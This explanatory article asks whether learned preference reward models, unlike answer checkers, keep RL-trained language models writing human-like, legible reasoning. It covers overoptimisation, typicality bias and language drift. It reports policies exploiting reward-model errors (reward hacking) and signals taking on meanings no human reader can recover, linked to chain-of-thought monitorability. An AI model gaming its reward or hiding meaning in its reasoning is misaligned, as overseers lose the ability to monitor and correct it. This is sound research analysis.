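# Learned reward models as implicit anchors to human-like text

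## Two kinds of reward and the anchor hypothesis

Late in training, most language models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer is usually either a second model, fitted to human judgments about which of two answers is better, or an ordinary program that checks whether the final answer is right. The anchor hypothesis holds that scores learned from people also keep a model writing roughly as people write, whether or not anyone intended this, and that scores from an answer-checking program do not have this effect. If that is correct, the move towards checkers would help explain why some recent models reason in text that people struggle to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning.

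### From base model to reinforcement learning

A neural network first learns to predict text. At each point in an enormous collection of documents, training adjusts the network to give more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model further to imitate good responses to example prompts.

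Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy that assigns a probability to each text that might follow a prompt. Reasoning models first write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they work through the problem, and then give a final answer.

In one step of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, a reward function gives each response a number, and the procedure changes the policy slightly so that the better responses become likelier. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero, judges "better" by comparison within the group. If response i has reward r_i, its advantage is

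A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards of all the responses to that prompt. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the tokens in the response, trace included; a negative one pushes it down. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate what reward to expect, and GRPO uses the group average instead. Since everything then depends on a response's peers, practitioners often draw far more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

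### Two scorers and one sum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and pick the better one. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to score well with that model. The reward model gives each text a number, and the difference between two texts' numbers estimates the log odds that a rater prefers the first text. A difference of 1.5 means a rater would prefer the higher-scoring text about 82 per cent of the time. The zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data.

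Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a checker. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models. For mathematics, the checker in *Tulu 3* extracts the final answer from a response, compares it with the known answer, and awards 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a checker can run unit tests, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) includes in its definition of RLVR.

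Suppose the policy is asked how much change Mina gets from a $20 note after buying four pens at $3 each. It writes three responses, the checker awards each one 1 or 0, and a preference model gives them the illustrative scores below.

| Response | Checker reward | Resulting advantage | Preference score | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars, so the change is 20 − 12 = 8. | 1 | +0.71 | 2.0 | +1.22 |
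| Four pens 一共 12 dollars, 所以 the change 是 20 − 12 = 8. | 1 | +0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars, so the change is 20 − 12 = 9. | 0 | −1.41 | −1.0 | −1.22 |

The checker reinforces the mixed-language response exactly as much as the plain English one. Rewards of 10 instead of 1 would change nothing, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. The preference scores here reinforce only the clear, correct response. A real preference model could also rank the fluent wrong answer above the mixed-language correct one if its raters cared more about readability or missed the subtraction error. That risk is one reason developers like checkers. A checker takes little compute and gives the same result every time, and flattering text does not raise its score, whereas a learned reward is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical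 guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible. Much of what people want from a model, such as general helpfulness, has no checkable answer, so developers still use preference models for it.

### Distance and drift

To say that a policy has moved, one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

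The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text is under P than under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

Suppose every response to some prompt is either all English or a mix of languages. The base model writes a mixed response one time in a hundred, and the trained policy one time in two. Averaging over the policy's responses gives KL(policy ‖ base) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. Averaging over the base model's responses gives KL(base ‖ policy) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. As the policy's probability of writing an all-English response approaches zero, KL(base ‖ policy) grows without limit because the base model nearly always writes such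 responses, while KL(policy ‖ base) never exceeds ln 100, about 4.6 nats, because the base model sometimes writes mixed ones. Lambert explains in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that SFT minimises the divergence averaged over its example data, while the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, a deduction for straying from a reference model, averages over the policy's own responses.

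Language drift occurs when a model's writing moves away from ordinary human usage, and researchers studied it before reasoning models existed. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two translation models, French to English and English to German, and trained them together only to improve the German. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The intermediate text still carried the information needed for the German translation, but it became less and less like English.

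Drift takes several forms. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker network to describe one of two pictures so that a listener network could pick it out. Some speakers lost their grammar and repeated a word such as "camping" over and over (structural drift). Others kept the grammar but changed what words meant, using "tree" for the ground (semantic drift). The hardest form to detect, pragmatic drift, can occur in readable text. It appeared even when the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. The speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still chose correctly because the caption had gained a further meaning for the two networks that no human reader could recover.

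In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the KL divergence from a distribution of human language to the policy, averaged over prompts, with traces and answers counted together. Nobody can compute the human distribution, so they treat it as fixed but unknown. Because this direction of the divergence averages over what people write, the measure grows without bound as a model stops writing that way. A policy that always produced the same impeccable English paragraph would also count as far from human language, because it would never produce the other paragraphs people might write. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing is drift in their sense, since bilingual people routinely switch languages mid-sentence.

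### The hypothesis in four claims

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, come close to stating the anchor hypothesis. When RLHF was the main form of reinforcement learning, they observe, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had either written or judged. Training on outcomes lacks this property and "might no longer incentivise legibility". They put it forward as a possibility, and their point covers human data of every kind, SFT examples included. Narrowed to preference models and checkers, and read as a causal explanation, the hypothesis needs four claims, any of which could fail while the others stood:

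1. A preference model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data.
2. Preference scores mark down text that is unlike human writing.
3. A checker has neither property: its verdict is as good on strange text as on ordinary text, and strangeness costs nothing.
4. This difference is what causes drift, and not something else that differs between the two kinds of training.

A reward model's unreliability on unfamiliar text does not by itself hold a policy in place, because the model can score gibberish too high as easily as too low. The unreliability anchors the policy only indirectly, by leading engineers to penalise drift from the starting model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, added such a KL penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were valid. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning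 from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the same reason and calls the starting model the "anchor policy". Replacing the reward model with a checker removes much of that reason. Lambert links the penalty's shrinking role to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Under the second claim, the preference model would itself be an anchor, because people dislike text they cannot follow and a model fitted to their choices would score such text low. This is plausible, but early practice did not depend on it. In their story-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent. Also, if the preference model scores only final answers, it can affect the trace at most indirectly. Korbak and colleagues suggest that because the same weights produce the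 trace and the answer, training the answer to score well may change the trace too.

Real checkers do not fit the third claim perfectly. *Tulu 3* deducts 10 from any response that fails to end properly and includes prompts whose checkers test the form of the text. DeepSeek's training system, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, has a format checker alongside its answer matcher. Such rules do constrain the writing, but only in the features they check.

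The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because runs with different rewards usually differ in many other ways. Even RLVR runs differ from each other. The *Tulu 3* models went through SFT and preference training before RLVR and kept a KL penalty during it, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from base model to RLVR. Lambert notes that reasoning models often dropped the penalty altogether, so a comparison of a typical RLHF run with a typical RLVR run changes the penalty as well as the reward. The lack of an anchor also doesn't cause drift on its own. Pretraining leaves what Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior", a strong tendency to use the trace much as people use language, and something has to push the policy away from it. A clean test would change only the source of the reward and keep the starting model, prompts, penalty and number of steps the same. Sullivan and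 Koller offer the most explicit theory of drift, but their experiments compare RLVR with SFT and don't include RLHF.

### Close to what?

"Near human-like text" can mean near the starting model, near human writing, or near text that raters like. Arguments about anchors often shift between these meanings.

A KL penalty usually penalizes divergence from the starting model, which is an imperfect stand-in for human writers. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1-Zero on web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and found that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy during training, so a policy could stay close to its reference throughout and still end up far from where it began.

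Closeness to human writing is a separate goal from correctness, and *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a model for both, to satisfy a checker and to stay close to human demonstrations. In its example of code repair, SFT produces small, human-like patches that do not reliably work, while RLVR optimizes for patches that work, regardless of whether they resemble a person's.

A preference model can pull a policy away from human writing even when it accurately predicts what raters like, because raters sometimes prefer a model's text to a person's. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was still about 65 per cent after a correction for length. Ziegler and colleagues' raters likewise preferred a policy that mostly copied whole sentences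 from the source over human-written summaries. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check" that favours the sort of response raters seem to like.

The mixed-language answer about the pens shows how much the three can differ. It may be fairly probable under a base model trained on both languages, and a bilingual shopkeeper might say it aloud, but a rater who reads only English would probably reject it. A KL penalty towards that base model might barely discourage the mixing, while a preference model fitted to that rater's choices could discourage it strongly.

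## Where a preference model's scores can be trusted

Experiments strongly support the first claim in the anchor hypothesis, that a preference model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. This limitation results from how developers make these models.

### From rankings to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early assistant model. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses written by about 40 contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of these responses came from the fine-tuned model. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

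The preference model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The developers remove the layer that predicts the next token and add one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To connect these numbers with the rankings they use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

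Training minimises the average of a logistic loss over the compared pairs. If y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l the other one, the loss for that pair is

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

When two scores differ by 1.5, as in the earlier example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater prefers the higher-scoring response, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater prefers the other response, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores together about four and a half times as strongly. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point could differ from prompt to prompt.

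The judgments behind the scores are noisy. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on one group of contractors predicted that group's choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy and other contractors' choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy. Changing the raters therefore lowered accuracy by less than three points, though changing the text can lower it much more.

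### What the comparisons leave open

The loss has one term for each compared pair, so a response that appears in no pair contributes nothing to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses to a single prompt. In one comparison A beats B, in another B beats A, and C is never compared. The paper studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For these methods, the loss reaches its minimum when the policy gives A and B half the probability each, but also when the policy produces only C. Similarly, if a separate reward model could set each score independently, it would need to give A and B equal scores to minimize the loss, but it could give C a score of 100 or −100 without changing the loss.

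A reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, so it cannot set each one independently. It scores a response that raters never compared by extrapolating from the features that predicted their choices among the responses they did compare. This sometimes works well. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9 per cent).

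A reward model can also extrapolate badly from a simple pattern. If the longer response was better in every compared pair, the model may keep giving longer responses higher scores without limit, although beyond some point extra length adds nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this example and reports that policies in the InstructGPT setting wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Comparisons may also barely cover some languages. More than 96 per cent of the InstructGPT data was in English, so few of its comparisons, if any, can have involved an answer like the half-Chinese one about Mina's pens.

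### Gold reward rises, then falls

Errors of this kind matter most when a policy trains against the scores. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

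Tracing such a curve in detail takes many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of the humans. They chose the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth of these for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

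They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and only the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The policy's weights stay the same, but the procedure behaves like a new policy whose KL divergence from the original is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 5.9 nats when choosing from 1,000 responses and about 10 when choosing from 60,000. The second method was reinforcement learning with PPO, with no KL penalty in the main runs.

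In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL(policy ‖ initial policy) and fitted the gain in gold score with

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α governs the early improvement and β the eventual decline. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, after which the policy is worse than at the start. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at ln d = α/β − 1. This formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

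Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so gold reward declined later and more gently. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so no fixed number of nats can serve as a safe limit for both methods.

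Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to extrapolation. The relation between proxy and gold weakens as the policy moves away from the responses in the comparisons. Ordinary noise in the proxy would not produce the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, choosing the highest proxy scores would select lucky noise along with real quality, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy. If quality and noise were both normally distributed with equal variance, for example, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold. Gao and colleagues also prove that the gold score would never fall if quality were normally distributed and the noise were normal or tightly bounded.

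The gold standard in this experiment is itself a reward model, so the curves don't show any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The proxies may also resemble the gold model more than any reward model resembles people. Still, the same pattern has appeared with other kinds of reward, and DeepSeek saw it with its own helpfulness model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with rubric rewards, which grade each response against a list of criteria. In its medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent.

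### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

If unfamiliar text is what makes the scores fail, then refitting the reward model to the text the policy now writes should help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this without collecting any new labels. They first argue that more comparisons from the original SFT model would not be a complete cure. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly has to compromise, and the best compromise for the SFT model's responses is generally not the best one for a later policy's. They therefore retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each pair the weight

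[π_now(y_w) × π_now(y_l)] / [π_SFT(y_w) × π_SFT(y_l)]

where π_now is the current policy's probability of writing a response and π_SFT is the SFT model's. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more.

On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model preferred 62.9 per cent of outputs to the reference summaries under ordinary PPO and 73.6 per cent under the full method. However, the method also changes the reference model for the KL penalty, and a separate single-run comparison suggests that this change produced much of the gain. In that comparison, ordinary PPO scored 59.6 per cent, PPO with only the new reference model 67.5, and the full method 71.7. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues also raised each one to the power 0.001, which drastically reduced the differences between them. The results are consistent with the explanation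 based on unfamiliar text, but they do not separate it from other possible causes.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers different evidence that a reward model's reliability depends on which policy it judges. Its benchmark requires a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how useful the model was for choosing the best of 16 responses. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the scores predicted results much less well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or had learned from a different set of prompts, and some of the highest scorers on the benchmark failed to improve the policy. Choosing from 16 responses moves a policy by only about 1.8 nats, so a reward model can do this well and still be of little use when the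 policy moves further from its starting point.

A learned reward does not always fail as soon as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on rewards from a judge model and compared those rewards with an answer key that the judge had no access to. Over 100 steps and 25,600 responses, the judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This is a mild counterexample, because the run was short and the judge was estimating whether answers were correct, which is a narrower task than predicting what people like. Also, in 57 per cent of the training groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and those groups put almost no pressure on the policy to exploit the judge's mistakes.

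### How far a given amount of data reaches

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model of training. In it, each of many possible responses has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. The policy can use the results of M pairwise comparisons, and its average KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about rewards can be at most K nats. Its expected gain in true reward over the base policy then satisfies

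gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the optimisation budget, M is the amount of preference data, and p measures how much comparisons collected for some prompts help with others. The smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM) sets the limit, so once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving further from the base policy cannot raise that limit.

The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so the reward of its choice follows the original normal distribution. To do better, a policy must shift probability towards higher rewards. If it shifts by K nats, a standard inequality from information theory bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This accounts for the square root in Gao and colleagues' choice of d.

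The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for any one prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the rest, so their expected reward remains μ. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, whose expected value grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Both bounds still hold when the raters' choices are noisy.

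Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this upper bound. The policy takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once, and chooses the highest-ranked candidate that the divergence budget allows. When both the budget and the number of useful comparisons are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. In practice, K should grow in step with ln(pM).

The usable distance, ln(1 + 2pM), grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For example, if p = 1, so that every compared response is a candidate for every prompt, the distance is about 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats with 300,000. Five hundred times the data less than doubles the distance and raises the ceiling on the gain only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. A smaller p lowers both distances but leaves the difference between them close to ln 500, or 6.2 nats, as long as pM stays large.

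Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, and compared how well different functions of M fitted these peaks. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, ln M 99.0 per cent, √M 80.3 per cent and M itself 57.1 per cent. The data convincingly rule out fast growth, but they separate √(ln M) from ln M only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M) did.

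The experiment used no human labels, its gold scores were not quite normally distributed, and it did not train a policy. Every response came from one fixed model, and the best of 8,192 samples is only about 8 nats from that model, so the experiment never reached the 13.3 nats of the illustration. It supports the claim that more data slowly extends the distance over which a preference model's scores can be trusted, but it cannot show how the preference model scores text that the starting model would almost never produce, which a policy might write after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

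### An unreliable score is not a low score

The bound concerns how much true reward a policy can gain, and it does not imply that a reward model will give unfamiliar text lower scores. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a reward model that made perfect use of the comparisons would give the average score, μ, to every response not included in them. This would mildly discourage unfamiliar text once the policy was doing better than average. But real reward models make errors on text far from their training data, and can score it too high or too low.

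An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the direction matters. A policy has three possible outputs, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It writes each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare output and 0 for the others, which makes the rewards 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so a test on ordinary text would mostly show it working. The policy is then trained on this reward with a KL penalty of strength λ. The optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/λ).

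| Policy | Share of rare output | Average reward | Average true quality | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy mostly learns to produce the best output instead of the middling one, and quality improves. If the penalty is weaker, the policy starts producing the rare output, and quality falls below its starting level while the reward keeps rising.

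If the spurious score of the rare output is −1 instead of 1, its reward drops to −0.16. The reward model is still badly wrong about that output, but at λ = 0.02 the policy almost never produces it and average quality reaches 0.90. An error that makes the score too low keeps the policy near its usual outputs, as the anchor hypothesis requires, because optimisation makes low-scoring responses rarer. Optimisation also makes high-scoring responses more common, so an error in the other direction draws the policy away. If a reward model's errors on strange text were evenly split between high and low, training would steer the policy towards the text scored too high.

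In GRPO, even a modest error in the proxy reward can give a response's advantage the wrong sign, if the error moves the response from one side of its group's average to the other. Training then makes a worse-than-average response more probable or a better-than-average one less probable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which this happens to two responses in a group.

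A preference model's score for text unlike anything the raters compared can be too high or too low, depending on which features of the compared responses the model learned to reward and whether the text has them. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the direction of the error.

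## Whether preference scores favour ordinary human text

Raters and reward models tend to favour familiar text, as the second claim in the anchor hypothesis requires. But researchers have also found nonsense that scores higher than good answers, and favouring the most familiar text does not necessarily preserve the range of what people write.

### A taste for the familiar

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring these habits to their comparisons. They call the result typicality bias and model it as an extra term in the reward:

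r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, π_ref is a base model, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to a given prompt. A base model gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, so its log probability measures how typical a response is. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good responses gets the higher score.

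To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the difference in average log probability per token predicted which response was rated more helpful. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. If a response goes from one standard deviation less typical than the other response to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave slightly lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

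Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, so α may partly measure good writing. This hardly matters for the anchor hypothesis, because typical text scores higher either way.

A second test in the same paper provides weaker evidence. Across four preference datasets, five smaller base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs. The lowest figures, 51.6 to 56.4 per cent, came from human comparisons of Reddit summaries. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the sampling error is about ±2 percentage points, so the lowest of these results are indistinguishable from chance. This test also did not control for correctness, and one of the datasets used GPT-4 as the rater.

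The anchor hypothesis holds only if the bias extends to text much stranger than anything in these datasets. If the relation stayed linear, a response whose tokens were on average 8 nats less predictable than its rival's would score about 4.6 points lower (0.57 × 8), making the odds roughly 95 to 1 against it. But the published odds ratios imply that one standard deviation in the HelpSteer comparisons was only about 0.6 nats per token, so a gap of 8 nats would be about 13 standard deviations. *Verbalized Sampling* suggests restricting the argument to meaningful responses, on the grounds that a well-trained policy would rarely write nonsense. This assumes what the anchor hypothesis is supposed to explain.

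Part of the bias may come from the language model on which a reward model is built. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of the ten gave significantly higher scores to more common English words, and five still did after controlling for how positive the words were. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, seven models favoured more common words before this adjustment and eight did after it. Christian and colleagues suspect that word frequencies in the underlying language model affect the scores. If so, a reward model would somewhat favour common words even if its raters did not.

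The highest and lowest scoring words varied widely between models. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, as an anchor to human-like text should when the question calls for an ordinary word. A 2-billion-parameter model from the same developer gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence. It ranked "sonder", an obscure word that a writer coined in 2012, near the top, and also scored it highly as an answer for the worst thing ever.

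### Sharpening the distribution

What typicality bias does to a policy depends on how the reward combines with the KL penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over the policy's responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the exact solution, which the earlier example with three outputs already used. Define a new distribution

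p(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r and substituting the result turns the objective into

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ p)

The choice of π cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is p itself. Now insert the reward with typicality bias, assuming that the model that measures typicality is also the reference model for the penalty. The factor e^(α ln π_ref/β) equals π_ref^(α/β), and the noise cancels because it is the same for every response. This leaves

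π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose there are two equally good ways to answer the question about Mina's pens, and the reference model writes "The change is $8" four times as often as "She gets $8 back". If α = β, the exponent is 2, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and the more common wording goes from 80 to 94 per cent of responses. If α = 3β, the exponent is 4 and the odds become 256:1.

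A checker has no typicality term and would reward both wordings equally, so under the same KL penalty the optimal policy would keep the odds at 4:1. If people also use the two wordings at 4:1, the policy trained with the checker matches human usage, while the preference model moves the odds to 16:1. On Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift, which averages over what people write, the 16:1 policy is about 0.11 nats from human language, and the distance grows without limit as α/β rises. Typicality bias therefore anchors a policy to the most predictable human text, which helps keep out strange writing but also removes much of the ordinary variety.

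The strength of the effect in practice is less clear because the estimates of α cannot be used directly in the formula. They multiply the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For two 200-token responses, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to only about 0.003 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, and 4:1 odds become about 4.2:1. Using 0.57 unchanged would give an exponent of 6.7 and odds of about 11,000:1. The smaller exponent can still matter when two responses differ throughout. If one 200-token response is one standard deviation (0.6 nats per token) more typical than the other, its odds, already much higher, are multiplied by a further factor of about 33.

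Instruction-tuned models repeat themselves. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that answers five requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94 per cent of calls. That paper traces the failure to post-training for instruction-following, which usually includes SFT, so it does not isolate the effect of preference scores. Models also keep much of their variety after this training. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. In one comparison the method recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity.

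Typicality bias is only one possible cause. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the problem to the training objective, whose optimum can be a narrow distribution when the penalty is weak, or even when a checker rewards several answers equally. In the formula above, with β = 0.02, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^5, about 148, whatever the source of the difference. If the rewards are equal, an answer that the reference model seldom writes remains rare, however good it is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that collapse is not inevitable. For some combinations of model and dataset, the model's outputs varied more than the human texts they were meant to match.

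### Nonsense with high scores

Learned rewards can also favour text that no person would write. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) on six tasks that each gave a reward of 1 to texts with a required feature and 0 to others. In two tasks, a learned classifier classified the text's sentiment as positive or negative. In the other four, a program checked for certain words. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty soon produced the required features, but the policy moved far from GPT-2 and its texts became repetitive. One published sample keeps repeating the word "charm". A KL penalty kept the policy closer to GPT-2, but it still lost variety.

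A sentiment classifier is a poor substitute for a preference model because it detects positive tone rather than judging whether text is worth reading. The experiment still shows that learning a reward from data is not enough to make it an anchor to human-like text. The results pool the classifier and word-matching tasks, so they cannot show whether the classifier restrained the policy better than the word-matching program did.

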